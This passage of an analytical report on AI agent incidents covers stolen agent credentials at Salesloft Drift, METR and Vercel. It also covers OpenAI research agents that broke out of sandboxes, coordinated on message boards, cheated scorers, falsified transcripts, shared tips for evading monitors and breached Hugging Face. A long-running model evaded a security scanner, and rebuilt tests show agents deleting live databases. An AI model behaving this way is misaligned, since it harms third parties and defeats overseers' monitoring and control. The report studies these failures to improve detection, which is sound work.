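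Companies' agents may also behave differently from those in the study, which were early prototypes whose scheduled tasks often failed to run. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study offers little evidence about agents that work unattended for long periods. Many companies would also restrict shell access or filter incoming mail. However, the successful requests needed little technical skill, and a company could repeat them before connecting an agent to a real mailbox. For instance, it could put an email containing a fake account number in a test inbox and have a colleague ask the agent for the whole email.

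## Stolen agent credentials at Salesloft and METR

An attacker who steals an agent's credential doesn't have to get the agent to cooperate, as outsiders did in the email cases, because the systems behind the agent accept the credential from anyone. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies. In March 2026, an attacker took a key from an agent at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of model access.

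### How the attacker obtained Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with potential customers. Many also connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept customer records and support requests. An administrator approves such a connection once, and Salesforce issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use another service without a password. Drift held these tokens for its customers.

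According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts its security notices, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Google analyst Tyler McLellan said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

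*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the known misuse from August 8 to at least August 18. The attacker queried Salesforce records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, mainly to find more credentials in them, such as AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

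Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both may be accurate, since 700 could be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Google's count may also include organizations that lost nothing. The attacker targeted Okta, which sells identity software and used Drift, but got nothing from it. Nobody has published a count of confirmed thefts.

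### Five days in Cloudflare's customer records

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed log of what the attacker did in its Salesforce records. All times are UTC.

- **August 12, 22:14.** The attacker logs in with the Drift integration's credential and lists the kinds of record available.
- **August 13.** The attacker looks up how support cases are structured and runs a broad query on them.
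- **August 14.** Over several hours, the attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, confirms that this is a production system and checks how many requests Salesforce allows.
- **August 16, 19:28.** After almost two days without activity, the attacker counts the support cases.
- **August 17, 11:11.** The attacker logs in from a new network address and exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deletes the export job to hide it.

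Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. It searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had evidently pasted into support requests. It found no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all. A website chat agent's stolen credential had nevertheless exposed keys to systems the agent was not connected to.

### Why Salesforce answered the queries

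Salesforce checked and accepted the token and the integration's permissions, much as the storage service did with Alice's key. Cloudflare had approved the Drift integration, and the logs recorded the attacker's activity under Drift's identity.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a similar problem with another group, which tricked employees into approving malicious apps. Because Salesforce itself issues the apps' tokens, their activity can look like that of a trusted integration. The apps also bypass password resets and the extra sign-in codes that protect employees' accounts.

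Few of the queries were strange on their own, because a program that prepares sales reports might also count accounts or list recently active users. Cloudflare believes the attacker checked the request limits to stay below them and avoid detection.

Drift's language model apparently played no part in the thefts. The attacker used a Python program to query Salesforce directly, so a more careful model or stricter instructions would not have helped. The same method works on any integration. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a second wave that began in late October 2025, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, a customer-management product, and gained access to the tokens of more than 200 organisations.

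Least privilege would have limited what the attackers could steal with a valid token, since a chat agent that collects website enquiries probably doesn't need to read the full text of every support case.

### Who noticed, and how the access ended

In its first notice, which CyberScoop dates to August 19, Salesloft said it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. The first known misuse of a token was 11 days earlier. A summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dates the start of the intrusion to March 22, almost five months before the notice.

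It is unclear which company noticed the incident first. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also credit Salesforce with "identifying a security incident", and neither company has said what revealed it.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which ended the attacker's access to those records. In its notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift "out of an abundance of caution" but did not mention stolen data. Cloudflare therefore had no reason to suspect that its records were involved until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on August 23.

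The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that on August 9 the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, after replacing its credentials.

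### The key stolen from METR

METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers ran agents on a personal server rented from Amazon's cloud. The researcher had vibe-coded a web application to manage them and put it on the public internet behind a Google sign-in. The sign-in check had a flaw that made it "fail open", meaning that it let everyone in when it broke. People would soon have noticed if it had locked them out, but this failure gave no warning, and the application stayed open to the internet for several days.

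METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential it used to access its model. The attacker also installed an SSH key, which allows remote sign-in to a server, and so could have returned even after the researcher fixed the sign-in page.

Keeping METR's key off a personal server would have been safer, although a different model might have refused to reveal it. METR has since tightened its rules on storing keys on personal servers.

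Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models. The usage was worth about $600,000, though the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR does not give exact dates, so the time to discovery is only approximately three weeks. METR discovered the theft when it recognised that a large increase in usage did not come from any of its evaluations, and traced it to the researcher's server.

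METR gives three reasons why this took so long:

- Its evaluations regularly use large amounts of model access. They also produce many spurious errors about exceeding usage limits, so staff had learned not to read much into such errors.
- Its usage dashboard did not show all users which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits.
- It was not paying for the usage, so no bill or budget would have stopped it, and it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

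According to METR, the attacker obtained only that one key and did not reach unreleased models, models' hidden reasoning or AI companies' confidential information. The claim is credible because the researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the server held none, and an outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings. METR does have a strong interest in this conclusion because AI companies trust it with secrets, and it made minor wording changes after showing some of them the post.

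Keeping sensitive material separate also protects it only if it is sorted correctly. In May 2026, an independent researcher told METR about a bug in its public transcript viewer that exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. Other attackers had probed the viewer that month, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

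After the March theft, METR added spending alerts to its keys where possible and reduced the number of meaningless alerts. It now reviews applications before researchers make them public.

### Vercel and the "Allow All" permission

The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, began with an AI office suite that the company had not bought. An employee had signed up for it with a work account. The suite, made by the startup Context.ai, had agents that could create documents and act in the user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this.

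In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, closed the environment and informed one affected customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Closing a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. The issuing service has to revoke them, as Salesforce did with Drift's tokens.

Vercel (2026) says the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then reached internal systems and read some customers' environment variables that the customers had not marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value after it is stored. These variables could still contain database passwords and API keys, and Vercel told customers to replace them.

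Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19 but has not said how it found out. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that a hacker claimed that day to have Vercel's internal databases and demanded $2 million. According to a timeline by Trend Micro, a security vendor, one customer said OpenAI warned them on April 10 about a leaked API key, which may have been an earlier sign of the breach. Only that customer has reported the warning, and the key could have leaked some other way.

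Vercel later found a few more victims by analysing its logs of environment variable reads. The logs therefore already contained evidence of those thefts when Vercel first listed affected customers.

### Which signal could have come first

For Drift, the earliest signal was the network address the requests came from. Genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, according to Clari/Salesloft. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's records from a different address, more than four days before the export. Okta points out that checking addresses works better for software than for people, because a program usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, while employees travel and work from home.

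The check has to compare each address with the exact list. That first login came from an AWS address, and AWS also hosted Drift, so a rule that flagged only unfamiliar hosting companies could have missed it. The attacker had also been inside Drift's AWS environment, and requests sent from Drift's own servers might have passed even an exact check.

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) provides the best evidence that the check works. Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses, so the attacker's attempts with a valid token failed. Okta sells related products, but this control was a setting in Salesforce. However, Okta found the attempts in its logs only after it learned of the Drift compromise. An alert when a valid token was used from an unapproved address would have revealed the theft, and Okta could have warned Salesloft.

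Salesforce could also compare activity across customers, which an individual customer could not do. Google listed only 20 network addresses for the whole campaign, which may have affected some 700 organisations. If the list is roughly complete, the same addresses must have appeared in many companies' records.

At Cloudflare, an alert based on data volume would have reached a person only after the data was gone, because the queries before August 17 were mostly small and the export took less than four minutes. A limit on export size could have stopped the export.

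| Signal | Drift's token at Cloudflare | METR's key |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Wrong from the first login on August 12 | METR does not report the addresses |
| Volume | Obvious only during the export on August 17 | High for three weeks, but resembled large evaluations |
| Cost | No charge reported | About $29,000 a day on average, but METR received no bill |

A spending alert could have warned METR much sooner. At the average rate, a $10,000 daily threshold on that key would have triggered an alert within about nine hours. But the attacker may have started more slowly, and METR's own evaluations might have regularly exceeded the same threshold. A useful threshold would therefore depend on what each key was for. A key for a researcher's side project could have a low threshold, while a key for large evaluations would need a higher one during planned runs.

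Vercel has not published enough detail for the same comparison. It logs variable reads, so one possible signal would have been a single account reading variables that belong to many customers. To use that signal, Vercel would have needed to know how often its own staff and software do this for legitimate reasons.

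## OpenAI's agents with and without monitoring

METR took about three weeks to recognise the misuse of its key. At OpenAI, staff saw research agents breaking their restrictions in May and June 2026 and let the work continue. In July, OpenAI's agents, with no human attacker directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI watched some of its other agents more closely. A second model reviewed the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents, and the company paused a long-running model that had worked around its restrictions. Comparing these agents shows how one company responded to warnings in different settings, but it cannot isolate the effect of monitoring because the agents had different tasks and safeguards.

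### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym in July, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to keep the agent offline and separate from the others. But all the agents could download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, and during training runs in May, agents had started leaving notes for one another there.

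An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the July message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

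Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the automatic scorer would notice. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

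The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and a system belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who noticed what

The technical report gives the following sequence. Where the last column is marked "nothing reported", someone may still have noticed something that OpenAI has not published.

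| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left the first message-board note, asking for a missing file | Nothing reported |
| Late May | Several reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Some scanned the internal network | A security alert led responders to the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
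| July 4–5 | Their heavy activity made the server fail | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline |
| July 7 | Security tests resumed | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and believed it was safe to restart |
| July 8 | They regained internet access and built a new board | Nothing reported |
| July 11–13 | They compromised Hugging Face | Nothing reported at OpenAI |
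| July 16–17 | No new step reported | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | They took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | No new step reported | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |

The alert on July 19 came 68 days after the first note on May 12. The gap is 90 days if counted from April 20, when the report says an agent wrote a file to the server, but a stray file is a much weaker sign than a message to other agents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents first extracted confidential data on July 11, eight days before the alert and nine days before OpenAI understood what had happened.

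For most of the 68 days, somebody at OpenAI had part of the evidence. The internal team saw the board about two weeks after the first note. By June 27, day 46, responders had traced the network scan to agents that were using the board, and the on-call staff could advise on whether to stop the run. In the remaining 22 days, the main problem was that people failed to judge and pass on what they had seen, so a more sensitive alarm might not have helped.

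OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. The July 19 alert concerned unusual account activity on OpenAI's own research systems and did not indicate an outside victim. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted the company. Until then, OpenAI had asked about the intrusion at Hugging Face only as a possible victim. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself.

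The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account early the next morning.

### Why the warnings did not lead to action

OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the on-call staff on June 27. They probably decided as they did partly because they expected odd behaviour. An agent taking a hacking test is meant to look for weaknesses, so a network scan that would be alarming in an accounting department could look like ordinary work. But this doesn't fully explain the decision, because the test did not call for supposedly isolated agents to exchange messages, and the staff had identified the message board.

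Different people also saw different parts of the problem. In May, the team saw an agent using the board and some internet access. In June, the responders saw a scan and the board. In July, another investigation found an administrator account that no person had created. Together, these findings meant that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, getting online and taking control of a shared server, but each one on its own could look like a contained technical fault.

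In July, OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in that server. It removed a shared credential, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server software's developer. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. These repairs were sensible for a software flaw, but the research model had trained while the board and the internet access existed, and its agents looked for new routes when the old ones closed. They were back online within about a day of the restart.

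The findings from May and June did not reach the people who decided about the restart. The technical report says that the board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It does not say who knew or where the information stopped. The rebuild cleared the board from the live server as a side effect, but OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so anyone who knew about the messages could still have found them there.

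Part of the difficulty was probably deciding which team should handle the problem. OpenAI's running page on the case, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says the company first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue. A security engineer would ask how the agents got through the server, while a researcher who studies whether models follow their instructions would ask why they kept trying. The technical report acknowledges that this behaviour does not fit neatly into existing incident categories and may need several specialist teams.

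None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some refused to take part, and one described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". But if an agent refuses only in its reasoning, nobody is warned unless a person or another program reads that reasoning.

### How far outsiders can check this account

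Almost all the evidence about who noticed what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the company's premises and looked mostly at the period from July 7 to 13. Their assignment excluded OpenAI's detection and response, so their report supports the account of what the agents did but not of what the staff did. OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly, since its technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says some "should" have.

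Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips for cheating on tests and avoiding human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, and an agent posted a way for the others to continue.

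OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. If the employees are right, this information also stayed with a limited group, though in this case people inside the company knew and the public did not.

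Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. The subpoena may produce better evidence, such as messages between the on-call staff and their managers that would show whether anyone argued for stopping the run on June 27.

### Coding agents under review by another model

OpenAI's staff use agents to write and run code, and another model reviews those sessions. OpenAI has said that this reviewer, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and commands. The company said the reviewer covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that more serious cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

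SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, in the first five months, the reviewer examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. Many of these came from tests in which staff tried to provoke misbehaviour. No real session reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden plan.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. METR's staff, by contrast, received too many spurious errors to take them seriously.

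The published figures include only the alerts the reviewer raised, not the bad sessions it missed. If "tens of millions" of sessions means 20 million, the reviewer raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. That would be reassuring if it caught nearly all the bad sessions, but the figures would look the same if it caught only one in ten and many more went unseen.

OpenAI reports that its AI reviewer flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice, which the reviewer would probably notice too. Employees and the reviewer might both miss a subtle change to a file.

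A random sample of sessions without alerts would be a better check. But if people carefully read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by a common statistical rule. Among 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000. To rule out rare failures, OpenAI would need a much larger sample or many planted examples that resemble the failures it worries about.

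The highest level of the severity scale is for something like a hidden plan, but an agent can cause severe damage without one, as the PocketOS agent did. An ordinary company would want to rate such damage at the highest level, even if the agent had explained every step openly.

The reviewer also saw actions only after agents had taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand. A review within 30 minutes can stop a session that is going wrong slowly, but it could come too late in a case like that of PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

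A reviewing model depends on the records it receives. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated from the July tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers or monitors read. Both statements can be true if the researchers' transcripts came from a different record than those logs. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not people, but a falsified transcript could mislead a human investigator just as easily.

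Newer models may make the reviewer's work harder. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that its Astra model's reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. A reviewer then has to rely more on the agent's actions, which often look harmless on their own.

### Where the monitoring did not reach

The reviewing models did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the highest risks. It is unclear whether this monitoring covered the May training runs in which the first notes appeared. If it did, the monitors either missed the notes or raised an alert that had no effect.

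OpenAI says its current system would have detected the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar problem.

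An alert also helps only if the people who receive it stop the run. On June 27, responders received an alert and correctly identified the message board, but the run continued. OpenAI therefore now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, and to define who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

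If the 30-minute rule had led responders to pause the tests by 12:33 on July 19, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would not have prevented the agents' breach of Hugging Face a week earlier.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot. The extra computing power needed may help explain why the company had not monitored everything before July.

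### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI reacted differently to another internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of staff monitored access to it, saw behaviour that earlier tests had not revealed, and withdrew access.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the competition's instructions to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its method. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

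OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries. The disclosure did little obvious harm because the method concerned a public competition. Closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had disclosed a customer list or an unreleased product.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step in a long session can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

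During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. Forgotten instructions were also part of the problem with Summer Yue's mailbox agent. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. The company then restored limited access.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The low severity rating seems generous, because the same command could have caused an outage on a production server.

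The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause and the decision to publish the problems. But he thinks that OpenAI has become too used to misbehaving models and that it responds only when they get in the way of a planned release.

The dates partly support his criticism. On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had restored access several weeks earlier, so the pause probably began before or close to the June 27 alert. By then, one part of the company had stopped a model because it would not stay in its sandbox, while another part let a test continue after agents had broken out of theirs.

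OpenAI does not say how long it took to notice the long-running model's behaviour, so this cannot be compared with the 68 days, but the difference in the response is clearer. A limited group of people used the long-running model, they were looking for problems, and withdrawing access was an accepted option. In the ExploitGym tests, tens of thousands of agents ran at once and nobody was waiting for any single agent's answer.

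### Rare combination or failure of security culture

OpenAI's technical report describes the July events as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The factors it lists are impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew those models away from their assignments.

Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that large test collections will always contain some impossible tasks, and that developers make models persistent on purpose because persistence is useful. In his view, only the messages were unusual, and they arose largely because persistent agents faced impossible tasks. He thinks the worst failure was in security culture, because staff saw the agents communicating and did not treat it as an emergency.

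OpenAI's figures support his account of how the conditions were linked. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join. For example, if each of the three conditions occurred in one test run out of ten and they were independent, all three would coincide in one run out of 1,000. If the first two usually produced the third, all three would coincide in closer to one run out of 100.

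Other cases also make the behaviour look less exceptional. The agents on the German wiki shared ways to cheat too, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Researchers have since tried to recreate the message-board behaviour in controlled tests. However, OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion remains the most serious case of its kind it has found among its models. "Rare" may therefore fairly describe the damage, but not the behaviour that led to it.

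It is harder to judge from outside whether the culture failed. At least some people at OpenAI took such problems seriously, since responders acted quickly once the server broke down in July and the company paused the long-running model. The published facts fit at least as well with the narrower explanation that staff acted when a service failed or a user was affected, but had no clear rule for agents that broke a boundary without causing visible harm. But it is arguably also a cultural problem if people need a written rule before they report that isolated agents are communicating with one another.

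### What carries over to ordinary companies

An office agent is much less likely to attack another company than these research agents were. OpenAI had removed safeguards, set hacking tasks and let the agents reason for far longer than its products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, its standard product instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also uses a second model to check risky actions in Codex before they happen. This check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested.

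These protections do not automatically come with the model. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may write different instructions and leave out the second check. It may also have less to monitor, because OpenAI can read its agents' full reasoning but Codex customers can read only a summary of their agents' reasoning. A customer's reviewer would have to work mainly from commands and their results.

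Some of the weaknesses were ordinary, however, and a company could have them without using an experimental model. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for the package server, as agents at many companies do. The server was a routine internal service that many programs could reach. The agents also found working credentials that people had left exposed, as the PocketOS agent did.

The handling of the June 27 alert may be the part that applies most directly to other companies. Suppose a company's on-call engineer learns from an alert at night that a reporting agent has been saving notes in a shared folder, where another agent reads them. Both agents are finishing their work and no customer has complained, so the engineer closes the alert. A week later the folder fills up, and a different engineer empties it and restarts the agents without knowing about the earlier alert. To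 prevent this, the company has to attach the first alert to the agents' record and make someone responsible for reading that record before a restart.

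## Rebuilding reported incidents to test their causes

Accounts of agent incidents usually describe the damage in detail and the cause only vaguely. It is still unclear why Lemkin's agent deleted SaaStr's database, or whether an experienced engineer would have made the same choice as Kiro at Amazon. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University published ROGUE-AI, a system for testing such causes by experiment. It rebuilds a reported incident offline with invented data and has current models work through it. The team collected 253 reports, verified 244 and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 replications.

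### How a replication works

If a report is right about the cause of an incident, the harm should happen more often when that cause is present. To test this, the researchers build one environment with the suspected cause, called the hazard, and a matched control that is identical except that it lacks the hazard. Agents get the same task in both, and a program then checks the files, database rows or sent messages to decide whether harm occurred. All but two of the 108 replications have at least one control.

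The effect of the hazard is the difference between the two harm rates:

τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard absent)

GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The difference, τ, is about 17.7 percentage points.

In the rebuilt version of the Replit incident, the agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. An introductory file states that the test and live versions of the app share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that fixes the search and runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control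 sessions. The rate differed greatly between models, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further sessions.

The controls were designed to produce zero harm. Tests that use a temporary database cannot touch live records, and the researchers checked that even an agent told to act recklessly did no harm in the controls. The controls confirm that the experiment measures the intended hazard, but the rate at which agents cause harm when the hazard is present is more informative.

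A positive τ also shows only that a hazard *can* cause the harm. The researchers had to reconstruct steps that the public reports left out, so Lemkin's agent may have reached its destructive command by a different route.

Language models did most of the building. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents wrote the replications, and a model from another company reviewed each one. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions. Harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the incident repeated in one version and not the other. The study's totals are therefore more reliable than its result for any one incident.

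### The Swedish television series

Before rebuilding any incidents, the researchers compared each report with the most detailed source they could find, such as a company's own investigation. They confirmed 168 reports as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources.

One of those two concerned *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the whole edited second season about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) put the claim in the headline, although the broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about an AI agent.

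TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but re-editing the season delayed the premiere until 2027.

Some of the coverage contradicted itself. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports TV4's explanation, "the human factor", under a headline that attributes the deletion to an agent. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation under the headline and then states as fact that an agent deleted the season. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more careful and, on the first day, described the AI claims as disputed.

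TV4's conclusion comes from its own investigation, so it isn't independent proof. But the claim about an agent rests entirely on unnamed sources, which is too little to count the case as an AI incident. In the Kiro case, by contrast, Amazon acknowledged that an engineer had been using an AI tool and disputed only whether the tool was to blame.

### What the catalogue contains

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were suitable for replication. In these, an action that the agent chose had caused the harm, and researchers could reproduce the incident without training a model. They fall into four groups:

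- 72 caused harm in real use.
- 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products.
- 28 came from AI developers' own evaluations.
- 10 came from reports about attack campaigns.

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two involved prompt injection. The most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by data disclosure and containment breaches (10 each). By contrast, 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks used prompt injection.

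Most of the real-world incidents had one of two causes. In 23 of them, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount of money. The deletion at DataTalks.Club is an example. In 21, the cause was unchecked authority, meaning the agent did roughly what it was asked but took a serious step that a person would have needed approval to take. For instance, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts.

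Models assigned these labels too. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the cause in 55. The order of the two leading causes is therefore uncertain. The finding that most incidents had no attacker is more secure, because at least 56 would still have none even if all six disputed incidents had one.

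A greater problem is that some incidents are more likely to become public than others. People notice a missing database quickly, but they may never learn that an agent sent a contract to the wrong person. Attackers also try to conceal what they take. The catalogue is good evidence that agents cause serious harm without an attacker, but 62 of 72 is a share of reported incidents, and the share among all incidents could be quite different.

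The catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. Companies used more agents in 2026, and journalists probably paid more attention to them. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from developers' own evaluations, so part of the increase may be due to developers becoming more willing to publish. Nobody can tell from these counts whether agents became more or less reliable without knowing how much work they did in each year.

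Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, and some of those involved company databases and cloud accounts. Only 17 incidents involved enterprise agents, such as assistants built into office software, and 15 of those were cases of prompt injection. The catalogue therefore has very little evidence about the mistakes enterprise agents make on their own.

### How often current models repeated the harm

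Wang and colleagues ran five models three times in each version of each replication. The table gives the share of sessions with harm.

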